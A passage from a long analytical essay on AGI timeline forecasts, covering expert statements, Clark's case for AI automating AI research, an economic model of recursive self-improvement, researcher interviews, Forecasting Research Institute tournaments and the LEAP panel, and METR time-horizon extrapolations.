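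A person can agree with LeCun about LLMs and still expect AGI soon, as some respondents to the polls of researchers do. Hassabis is the clearest example. *Fortune* reported from Davos that he, like LeCun, doubted that LLMs were a path to human-level intelligence. According to 24matins, Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome in October, when he gave his date of 2028 or 2029. He seems to think that researchers will find the missing pieces within a few years, and his company is among those looking for them. LeCun told his audience in Paris that the big companies are all stuck on the same dominant approach because any that left it would risk falling behind. If he is right, a missing idea will take longer to find than one would expect from the amount of money in the field.

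### Whether AI must learn on the job

Karpathy, Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun object more specifically that an LLM stops learning when its training ends. It can still use whatever fits into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but this doesn't change the model. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* lists this lack of lasting memory among LeCun's objections. Karpathy calls it one of several gaps that he expects will take about a decade to close. The milestone in Sutskever's forecast is a system that can learn as well as a person and then becomes superhuman by learning. Sutton goes furthest and thinks it is a mistake to start with a system that learns by imitating text and has no goals or experience of its own.

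A new employee at a tax office is slow and makes mistakes on her first day. After six months she knows which clients send their papers late, which rules the local inspector cares about and which colleague to ask about pensions. An LLM doing the same job could keep notes and reread them every morning, and its developer could retrain it now and then. People who expect AGI soon generally think notes, longer context windows and frequent retraining will be good enough, while those who expect it later think most of what the employee has learned would never be written down in the notes.

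The most popular evidence for early dates doesn't show whether models can learn on the job. Clark relies heavily on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. By his account, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. But a model starts each of these tasks fresh, and none of them requires six months of experience at a company. The horizon could reach a month while models remained bad at the parts of a job that require such experience. A better test would give a model the same job for 60 days and check whether it does better on the last day than on the first.

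This matters a great deal for Karpathy's milestone, an AI that can work as an employee. It matters less for Clark's, an AI that trains its successor, because Clark thinks much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The earliest forecasts mostly depend on AI accelerating its own development. Clark makes the argument step by step, mainly from public information.

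He begins with coding. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, the best model solved about 2% of them when the test was released in late 2023. By the spring of 2026 the best score was 93.9%. He then discusses the skills that AI research needs. On CORE-Bench, where a system has to use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results, the top score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also gives its models a small training program and asks them to make it run faster. The average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

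He argues that AI research is mostly this kind of work. Researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Ideas as original as the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, are rare. So a system without much originality could still improve AI, though more slowly than one with brilliant ideas.

Clark acknowledges evidence against his forecast. In one test, AI systems had to improve small language models through further training. The best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human teams. When mathematicians set a Gemini model to work on about 700 open problems, it produced 13 solutions, one of which they found interesting. People also still cite Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo ten years earlier, as the best example of machine creativity, and Clark considers this weak evidence against his view. These doubts are why his estimate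 for 2027 is only 30%.

Most of his evidence comes from tasks that a computer can score, and models improve fastest on those. Choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing time can't be scored this way. His argument is strong for the engineering half of AI development, as he says himself, but much weaker for the other half. His 60% therefore depends on how much originality that other half needs, which is a matter of judgement.

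Anthropic has also published internal figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. This increase may overstate the gain in progress, since some of the code may be code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as neither here yet nor inevitable. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that if anything he expected the trend to speed up.

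Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback would have to be before progress could accelerate without any further increase in researchers or computing power. They write $A$ for the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot A$ for the rate at which it improves, and $C$ for the capabilities of AI models. An elasticity, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

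$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The second term is the loop that people worry about, in which better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models find better algorithms. As an invented example, suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.8%. The loop then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, so progress would slow down unless companies kept adding people and computers.

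Cunningham's team measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that to reach the threshold, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for a 15% gain. So AI may already be speeding up its own development considerably without having reached the threshold. The team call their estimate rough and think the effect has been getting stronger.

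Their model also separates the automation of AI research from explosive progress in AI, which forecasters often treat as a single event. AI could take over all of AI research, as Clark expects, and progress might still not explode, because good ideas could become harder to find or experiments could have to wait for computing power. Someone can therefore accept Clark's estimate of 60% by 2028 without accepting that AI will be able to do everything else by 2029.

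### Interviews with 25 researchers

Public statements come mainly from famous people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports anonymous interviews with 25 less prominent people, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of them worked at a leading AI company and four had previously done so. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

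Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear route that needs only steady improvement, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Fifteen people, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that models could easily come up with ideas and that the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad.

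One company researcher estimated that METR's time horizon would reach 40 hours, a working week, in the spring of 2027. He assumed that it doubles every four months and said that reaching 40 hours would take about five more doublings, or 20 months. A PhD student expected current models to fail to come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea until afterwards.

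The participants also offered explanations for the divide. Company researchers talk about self-improving AI at work, and their managers encourage them to, but a university researcher who raises it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot", as one participant put it. A professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies remember what the sceptics said two and four years earlier, and that it turned out to be wrong.

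A sample of 25 is good for finding out what reasons people have. If one in ten researchers holds a view, the chance that at least one of 25 randomly chosen researchers holds it is $1-0.9^{25}$, or 93%. A sample this small is much worse for measuring how common a view is. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if the sample were random, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 61% to 91% of all researchers holding that view. The range would be wider for the seven company researchers alone.

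Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random either. They invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly would rarely have been invited or accepted. The university participants were therefore probably more open to the idea than most academics, so the gap between companies and universities may be larger than it appears in the interviews. Field's team also used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts, and only one person identified the themes.

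The interviewers did not ask for a year in any of their 14 main questions, so the interviews can't show how many company researchers expect AGI by 2030. They do explain why these researchers tend to expect faster progress.

### What insiders know and what they gain

According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders were saying in January 2025 that AGI was two to five years away, between 2027 and 2030. In December 2024, surveyed AI researchers had a combined median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. The milestones differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than a decade.

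Company staff see new models before the public does, but this may help their forecasts less than it seems. Suppose a company's best unreleased model is six months ahead of anything the public can use, and an insider and an outsider both extend the same trend. The insider's date should then be about six months earlier. For their dates to differ by ten years, the insider would have to have seen something that changes the trend, or have become far more confident that it will continue. Clark's essay suggests the second explanation. He has access to Anthropic's models but still argues from public benchmarks, so an outsider can check nearly all of his evidence and disagree only with the conclusion.

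Of the 20 people who gave Field's team a clear view on whether companies will release AI that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep it for internal use and only four expected them to release it. If the ten are right, outsiders will know less and less about how close the milestones are, and statements by company staff will deserve more weight than they do now.

The companies have clear financial incentives. A startup founder told Field's team that they have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations. Anthropic published its figures on self-improvement while it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. But the same post called for an industry-wide pause, which is unlikely to attract investors. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the warnings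 from Amodei and Altman were the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

He has given different explanations for them. He described Amodei to Forlini as "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Two weeks earlier in Paris, responding to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, he had suggested that the safety talk was partly a show of ethics and that calls to restrict open models were a way to capture the market. There is fairly good evidence that the staff, at least, are sincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that employees "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and some staff have taken time off or sought counselling because of such fears. Sincere people can still be wrong, and their mistakes are less likely to be challenged in a company where most colleagues share their beliefs.

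A chief executive's prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 is weaker evidence if executives have an incentive to make it even when it is false. If executives would predict it 90% of the time when it is coming and 30% of the time when it isn't, a reader who gave it a 30% chance should move to 56% after hearing one do so. If they would predict it 70% of the time even when it isn't coming, because doing so helps them raise money, the reader should move only to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but the second pair seems closer to the truth. A tenth executive who makes the same prediction adds even less evidence, since all ten have similar reasons to make it.

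Some of Field's participants mentioned that early believers tend to join these companies, which could make the staff's dates early even if nobody were exaggerating. The four former employees in the sample had mixed views on how clear the path is. That fits both selection and exaggeration, and four people are too few to tell the two apart. But selection can't explain why Hassabis took seven years off the late end of his forecast, because he had already been running an AI laboratory for over 15 years.

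The people who forecast later dates also have an interest in being right. LeCun's company has raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, on the premise that other AI companies are taking the wrong approach. Sutskever runs a company whose plan makes most sense if research ideas matter more than scale. Marcus has been a prominent critic of the current approach for years, and his reputation would suffer if it worked. Self-interest is a reason to discount the forecasts of both the company heads and the sceptics, though probably more for the company heads, who have far more money at stake.

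80,000 Hours thinks company leaders have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, but too optimistic, and that advanced AI will probably arrive a few years later than they say. That adjustment seems reasonable. Adding three years to the leaders' January 2025 range gives 2030 to 2033, mostly after 2030.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest warrant less skepticism. When Hassabis said in January that AI was nowhere near AGI, he was also in charge of selling Gemini and had little to gain by saying so. The date he gave in October suits his company much better, but because he had already been willing to give an inconvenient answer, his change of mind is more informative than another early date from Musk.

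## Forecasting tournaments and panels since 2022

Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests ways of making forecasts more accurate, has put the same questions about AI to specialists and superforecasters and rewarded them for accuracy where it can. Company leaders, by contrast, choose their own questions and lose little if their dates turn out wrong. The specialists and superforecasters both expect AGI much later than most company leaders do, and give it less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

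### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months and closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast risks including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

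One question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the timeline results with the institute, gives these median answers.

| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

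The superforecasters therefore gave a 99% chance that advanced AI would arrive after 2030 or never, the experts 97% and the AI specialists 91%. A straight line between each group's 2050 and 2100 answers reaches 50% in about 2077 for the superforecasters and 2056 for the experts.

Relying on Bostrom's judgment lets the question take the whole system into account. If it listed particular tests instead, a system might pass them all and still not be what anyone meant by AGI. But forecasters have to predict both what machines will do and what Bostrom will call it. His 2012–2013 survey defined human-level AI as able to do most jobs as well as a typical person. A forecaster who expected him to keep that standard would give an earlier date than one who expected a stricter standard, even if they agreed about the technology.

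Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 104 in 2077. The superforecasters presumably didn't expect him to live that long, so they must have treated him as a stand-in for any well-informed judge.

At most 32 of the 80 superforecasters and 15 of the 89 experts answered the question, and more than half of those experts specialised in something other than AI. The 9% for 2030 is the median of only five AI specialists' forecasts, so it could have changed a lot if one of them had dropped out.

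Those who did answer may also have been unusually optimistic about AI. After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 59 experts for the chance of AGI by 2070. The medians were 13% and 25% respectively, lower even than the tournament's figures for 2050. However, the later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. That is probably a stricter test than the tournament's, which relied on Bostrom's judgement. The later survey also didn't reward accuracy, so the extra respondents may not be the main reason for the drop.

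A second tournament question used a list of four abilities instead of a judge. A single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a 90% range of 2029 to 2097. Both groups put these abilities at least ten years before their 50% date for Bostrom's affirmation, so they apparently expected him to require more than these four abilities.

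In the teams' written arguments, people with early dates pointed to language models that kept beating expectations and to the idea that AGI needs only more scale. People with late dates replied that optimists had been wrong for much of AI's history of about 75 years, and that a fundamental breakthrough was still missing. One team thought its members differed mainly in whether they projected from the previous two years or took the long view. Another conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

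The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters' general track record therefore isn't enough to decide which group to believe.

### How LEAP recruits and pays its panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys, or waves. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether they have changed their minds, whereas large surveys of AI authors mostly reach different people each time.

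Those first waves included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. They also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The institute looked for experts whom a government might consult, including highly cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, contributors to large AI models and staff at think tanks. It also let invitees recommend others.

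Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's own lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy specialists but 3.5% for people in industry. These rates are low even for AI surveys, but LEAP also takes much more work. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which concern about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by raking, a method that adjusts each person's weight until the sample roughly matches the invited group on several characteristics at once. After weighting, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the sample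 and laboratory staff 16%, and the overall results had barely changed. That is reassuring, but weighting only makes the laboratory staff who took part count about twice as much, so it can't correct the results if they differ from those who didn't.

LEAP pays people using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which honesty is the best strategy. The best-known example gives a penalty of $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who really believes the probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

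$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on what the person says, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. Someone who believes the probability is 20% but says 50% to sound bold can expect to lose money.

Paying panelists for accuracy works for questions that resolve within a year or two, but the institute can't pay anyone in 2027 for being right about 2050. Murphy and colleagues hope to identify the panelists who are most accurate on near-term questions and then look at their long-range forecasts. It is not yet known whether people who are accurate in the near term are also accurate over the long term.

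### LEAP's dates for AGI

LEAP asked its panel about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then said when they expected this to happen, assuming it does (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

The definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only matched the average film editor would not qualify.

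A footnote in the same post defines the event differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard is harder to meet because the AI must beat the best person instead of the 90th percentile, but easier in that it sets no cost limit and would let a system fail at an entire small occupation. The main text's version has the detail one would expect of a survey question, and the footnote reads like a loose summary of it. If panelists saw the footnote's wording, the dates below refer to a somewhat different event.

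The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Removing the condition means multiplying the probabilities by 0.8.

| Year | Experts' chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Experts' overall chance |
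|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall 50% date, about 2057, is a linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. It is about seven years later than the 2050 a reader would take from a headline about the survey.

The earliest published point is 2039, so estimating the chance by 2030 requires another assumption. If the probability rises evenly from the date of the survey, about a third of the 25%, or 8.6%, falls before the end of 2030. Multiplying by 0.8 reduces this to about 7%, leaving 93% for later or never. People's probability curves often rise more slowly at first, which would make the chance by 2030 even lower.

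All the overall figures are also approximate because they multiply two separate medians, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. An example with three invented panelists shows the problem.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Panelist C | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
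| Median | 80% | 50% | 47.5% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall forecasts is 47.5%. Multiplying medians works best when people who think AGI is likely also expect it early, because the same person then tends to be in the middle on both questions. That pattern seems plausible for LEAP, so the error may be small, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

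LEAP's overall 50% date is about 15 years later than the 2042 that AI authors gave for HLMI in December 2024, even though HLMI includes physical work and LEAP's AGI doesn't. This may be partly because LEAP reports medians, while the survey of AI authors averages everyone's probabilities, which gives more influence to the minority who expect AI very soon. LEAP's definition also mentions every occupation, and AI authors gave much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, but this probably matters less than it seems, since LEAP has found little difference between professions.

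### What else the panel expected

Participants in the same wave also forecast when an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate, on METR's time-horizon measure. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The median expert therefore expects AI to complete a day-long programming task almost three decades before AGI becomes more likely than not. People who predict AGI's arrival by extrapolating time horizons would expect a much shorter gap.

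Panelists also estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

Levels 9 and 10 together roughly match the definition of transformative AI, so the panel's experts gave it about a 35% chance by 2040. The AGI answers imply only about a 22% chance by the same year. Some experts may think AI could change the world as much as agriculture did and still fail LEAP's test for AGI, perhaps because it remains poor at a few occupations. But the comparison is loose, because the 35% is an average and the 22% comes from medians.

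LEAP had asked the Richter question in its first wave, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The change is modest, but because the same people answered twice, it is better evidence of a change of mind than most comparisons between surveys. Across all participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

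### Settling a question by panel agreement

LEAP's AGI question replaces the tournament's single judge with a majority vote. This makes one person's eccentric standard matter much less, but panelists still have to forecast opinion as well as technology. A panelist might expect AGI in 2029 but think her colleagues will take three years to acknowledge it. She would then answer 2032 and be counted as expecting AGI after 2030. Her worry is reasonable, since the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagreed in the winter of 2025–2026 about whether AGI had already more or less arrived.

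A delay of a few years would barely change a forecast of 2057, but it could make panelists' stated probability of AGI by 2030 lower than the one they privately hold. It is also unclear who would vote. People giving dates in the 2040s are forecasting a panel's verdict, but LEAP is due to end in 2028, so there will be no panel in the 2040s unless the institute extends the project or reassembles the panel.

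### Differences between kinds of expert

The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the AGI question gives one set of dates for all experts together. The best evidence on whether professions differ comes from the first three waves, in which the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every question that clearly measured the pace of progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance would produce about 20.

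This counts against the common belief that economists are sceptics and people in industry are enthusiasts, but less than it might appear. Each group had between 68 and 119 people, so the comparison could reliably detect only a fairly large difference. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expect AGI by 2030 and the other 56 don't, an industry average would mostly hide the difference between them.

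In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much later dates than the experts. In LEAP's first waves, they still usually expected less progress when the two groups disagreed. By the spring of 2026, however, their median dates for AGI and for eight-hour software tasks were slightly earlier than the experts'. They may have been correcting an earlier mistake, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

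Karger and Kuusela (2026) led a study of AI's economic effects that asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter's summary, the groups gave fairly similar answers, but the superforecasters leaned towards slower progress.

### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios

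LEAP's first wave had also described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and it matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario is between the two.

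The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving 49% for the moderate one. But it had asked the experts "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

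A blogger who writes as titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a probability $p$. If it happens, she expects a share $s_1$ of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects a share $s_0$ to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

$$S=p\,s_1+(1-p)\,s_0$$

With $p=23\%$, $s_1=85\%$ and $s_0=20\%$, the answer is 35%, well above her real belief. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so her best answer was the probability-weighted average. If LEAP had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Hardly anyone would have worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

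Running the formula backwards shows how little the published 23% reveals. The shares in this table are invented.

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it isn't | Chance of rapid progress implied by 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 5% | 20% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

A panelist would give the same number for both questions if she trusted her colleagues completely, or if she expected their mistakes to cancel out. Many respondents may also have ignored the wording and given their own probability. The scenarios and instructions ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, later said that he had misread the question. Nobody can tell from the answers whether most respondents misread it in that way, but if they did, the institute's first description was more accurate than the corrected one.

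The 2026 AGI question avoids most of this problem because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote. They are still predicting what the panel will say, though, rather than what will be true.

By early December 2025, the institute had changed its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that panelists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and that a vote at least gives the institute a result for scoring forecasts and paying forecasters. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that predicting the vote separates a stubborn panelist's own views from the panel's, and that none of the report's main findings rested on this question alone. That is fair, but the question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and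 the institute had put its result in the announcement.

titotal suggested asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and then adding questions about the vote that the institute could score. This would have made the survey slightly longer and given readers the number they wanted.

Bouchard's other main complaint was that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. In that scenario, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Someone who expected AI to stall still had to choose "slow", and seeing so much progress labeled "slow" could have led others to raise their expectations.

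One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario far more than 28% if they had thought it ambitious. Bouchard answered that this reasoning could be used to defend any result, since a figure of 95% could equally be taken to show that respondents were not misled by the framing. She is right that measuring the framing's effect would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question.

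The complaint now looks only partly right. The household robots in the slow scenario still look ambitious, but the programming part no longer does. By early 2026, the best models succeeded half the time on METR's software tasks that take people about 12 hours, although these tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered risks from AI. Wave 10, which closed on 7 July, covered its benefits. It used the earlier scenarios as conditions, asking for forecasts under different rates of AI progress to 2030 instead of a new date for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The superforecasters of 2022 had also distinguished advanced AI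 from rapid economic growth. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 but only 3.8% to transformative AI, which that survey defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

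## Forecasts from trend models and prediction platforms

Specialist forecasters publish the calculations behind their dates, which surveys and panels seldom do, so readers who disagree can find the number they dispute and change it. In August 2026, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project had median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for the arrival of an automated coder. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected AGI, under the platform's stricter definition, in late 2032.

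### Cotra's estimate from the brain

The first calculations of this kind compared computers with the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and when a computer would match it. AI Futures Project reports that in 1988 he predicted AGI by 2010 and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain. Earlier forecasts had estimated how much it would take to run one. She then projected how much computing power developers would have and how much more they could do with it as algorithms improved. Forecasters call the combination effective compute, which doubles when a new algorithm needs half as much computing power for the same result. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

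Sarma and colleagues recount that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than she had assumed, and that her 2022 update gave earlier dates. Tom Davidson extended her approach by modelling how AI speeds up AI research. His model originally gave a date of 2040, but with newer data it gives one around 2030.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. A thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the forecast date by about two and a half years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but by ten years if growth slows to one doubling a year.

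### The time-horizon calculation

The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, but its reference point is a benchmark, METR's time horizon, instead of the human brain. Its forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length they think an automated coder would need.

The simplest version fits on one line. If the horizon is now $h$, the required horizon is $H$, and the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

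$$T=d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}$$

In May 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, the average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would take 65 months, until late 2031.

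The next table repeats the calculation for other requirements. Its last column shows the results if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | 4 months, then accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.7 | April 2028 | September 2029 | November 2027 |
| One working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 | June 2028 |
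| Three working years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 | August 2028 |
| A hundred working years | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2035 | February 2029 |

Raising the required horizon from one year to three adds 1.6 doublings, which delays the coder by six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower one. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the requirement hardly matters, because all the remaining doublings together take at most 40 months and the horizon passes every finite length by September 2029.

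Nobody knows how long a horizon is required. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of a hundred years would be needed. In April 2026 he cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the project.

The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks resemble a company's coding work and that 80% success is good enough. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) doubt both assumptions. They consider 80% too unreliable for many professional uses, and note that the tasks don't involve incomplete information, limited resources or coordination with other agents. The trend is also getting harder to check, because METR has to pay skilled people to spend longer on each new task.

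### What the full model adds

The AI Futures Project's model measures progress against effective compute instead of calendar time. Its forecasters expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow in a few years, since companies can't keep increasing both at the present rate. That would lengthen the doubling time, though AI that helps with AI research would shorten it. The model runs many simulations with different values for these effects, and the results form a forecast with early and late tails.

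The model also lets the time horizon accelerate even if effective compute grows steadily. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gives two reasons to expect this. One is that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. The other is that long tasks share many skills. An AI that can manage a hundred-year project already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes, so it needs to learn little more for a 500-year project, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many separate skills.

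The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, pointed out that METR takes its task lengths from people who succeeded. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. An AI that completes 30% of such tasks would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour, despite being far better at them than almost everyone. The measured horizon could therefore stay finite after AI had overtaken most experts.

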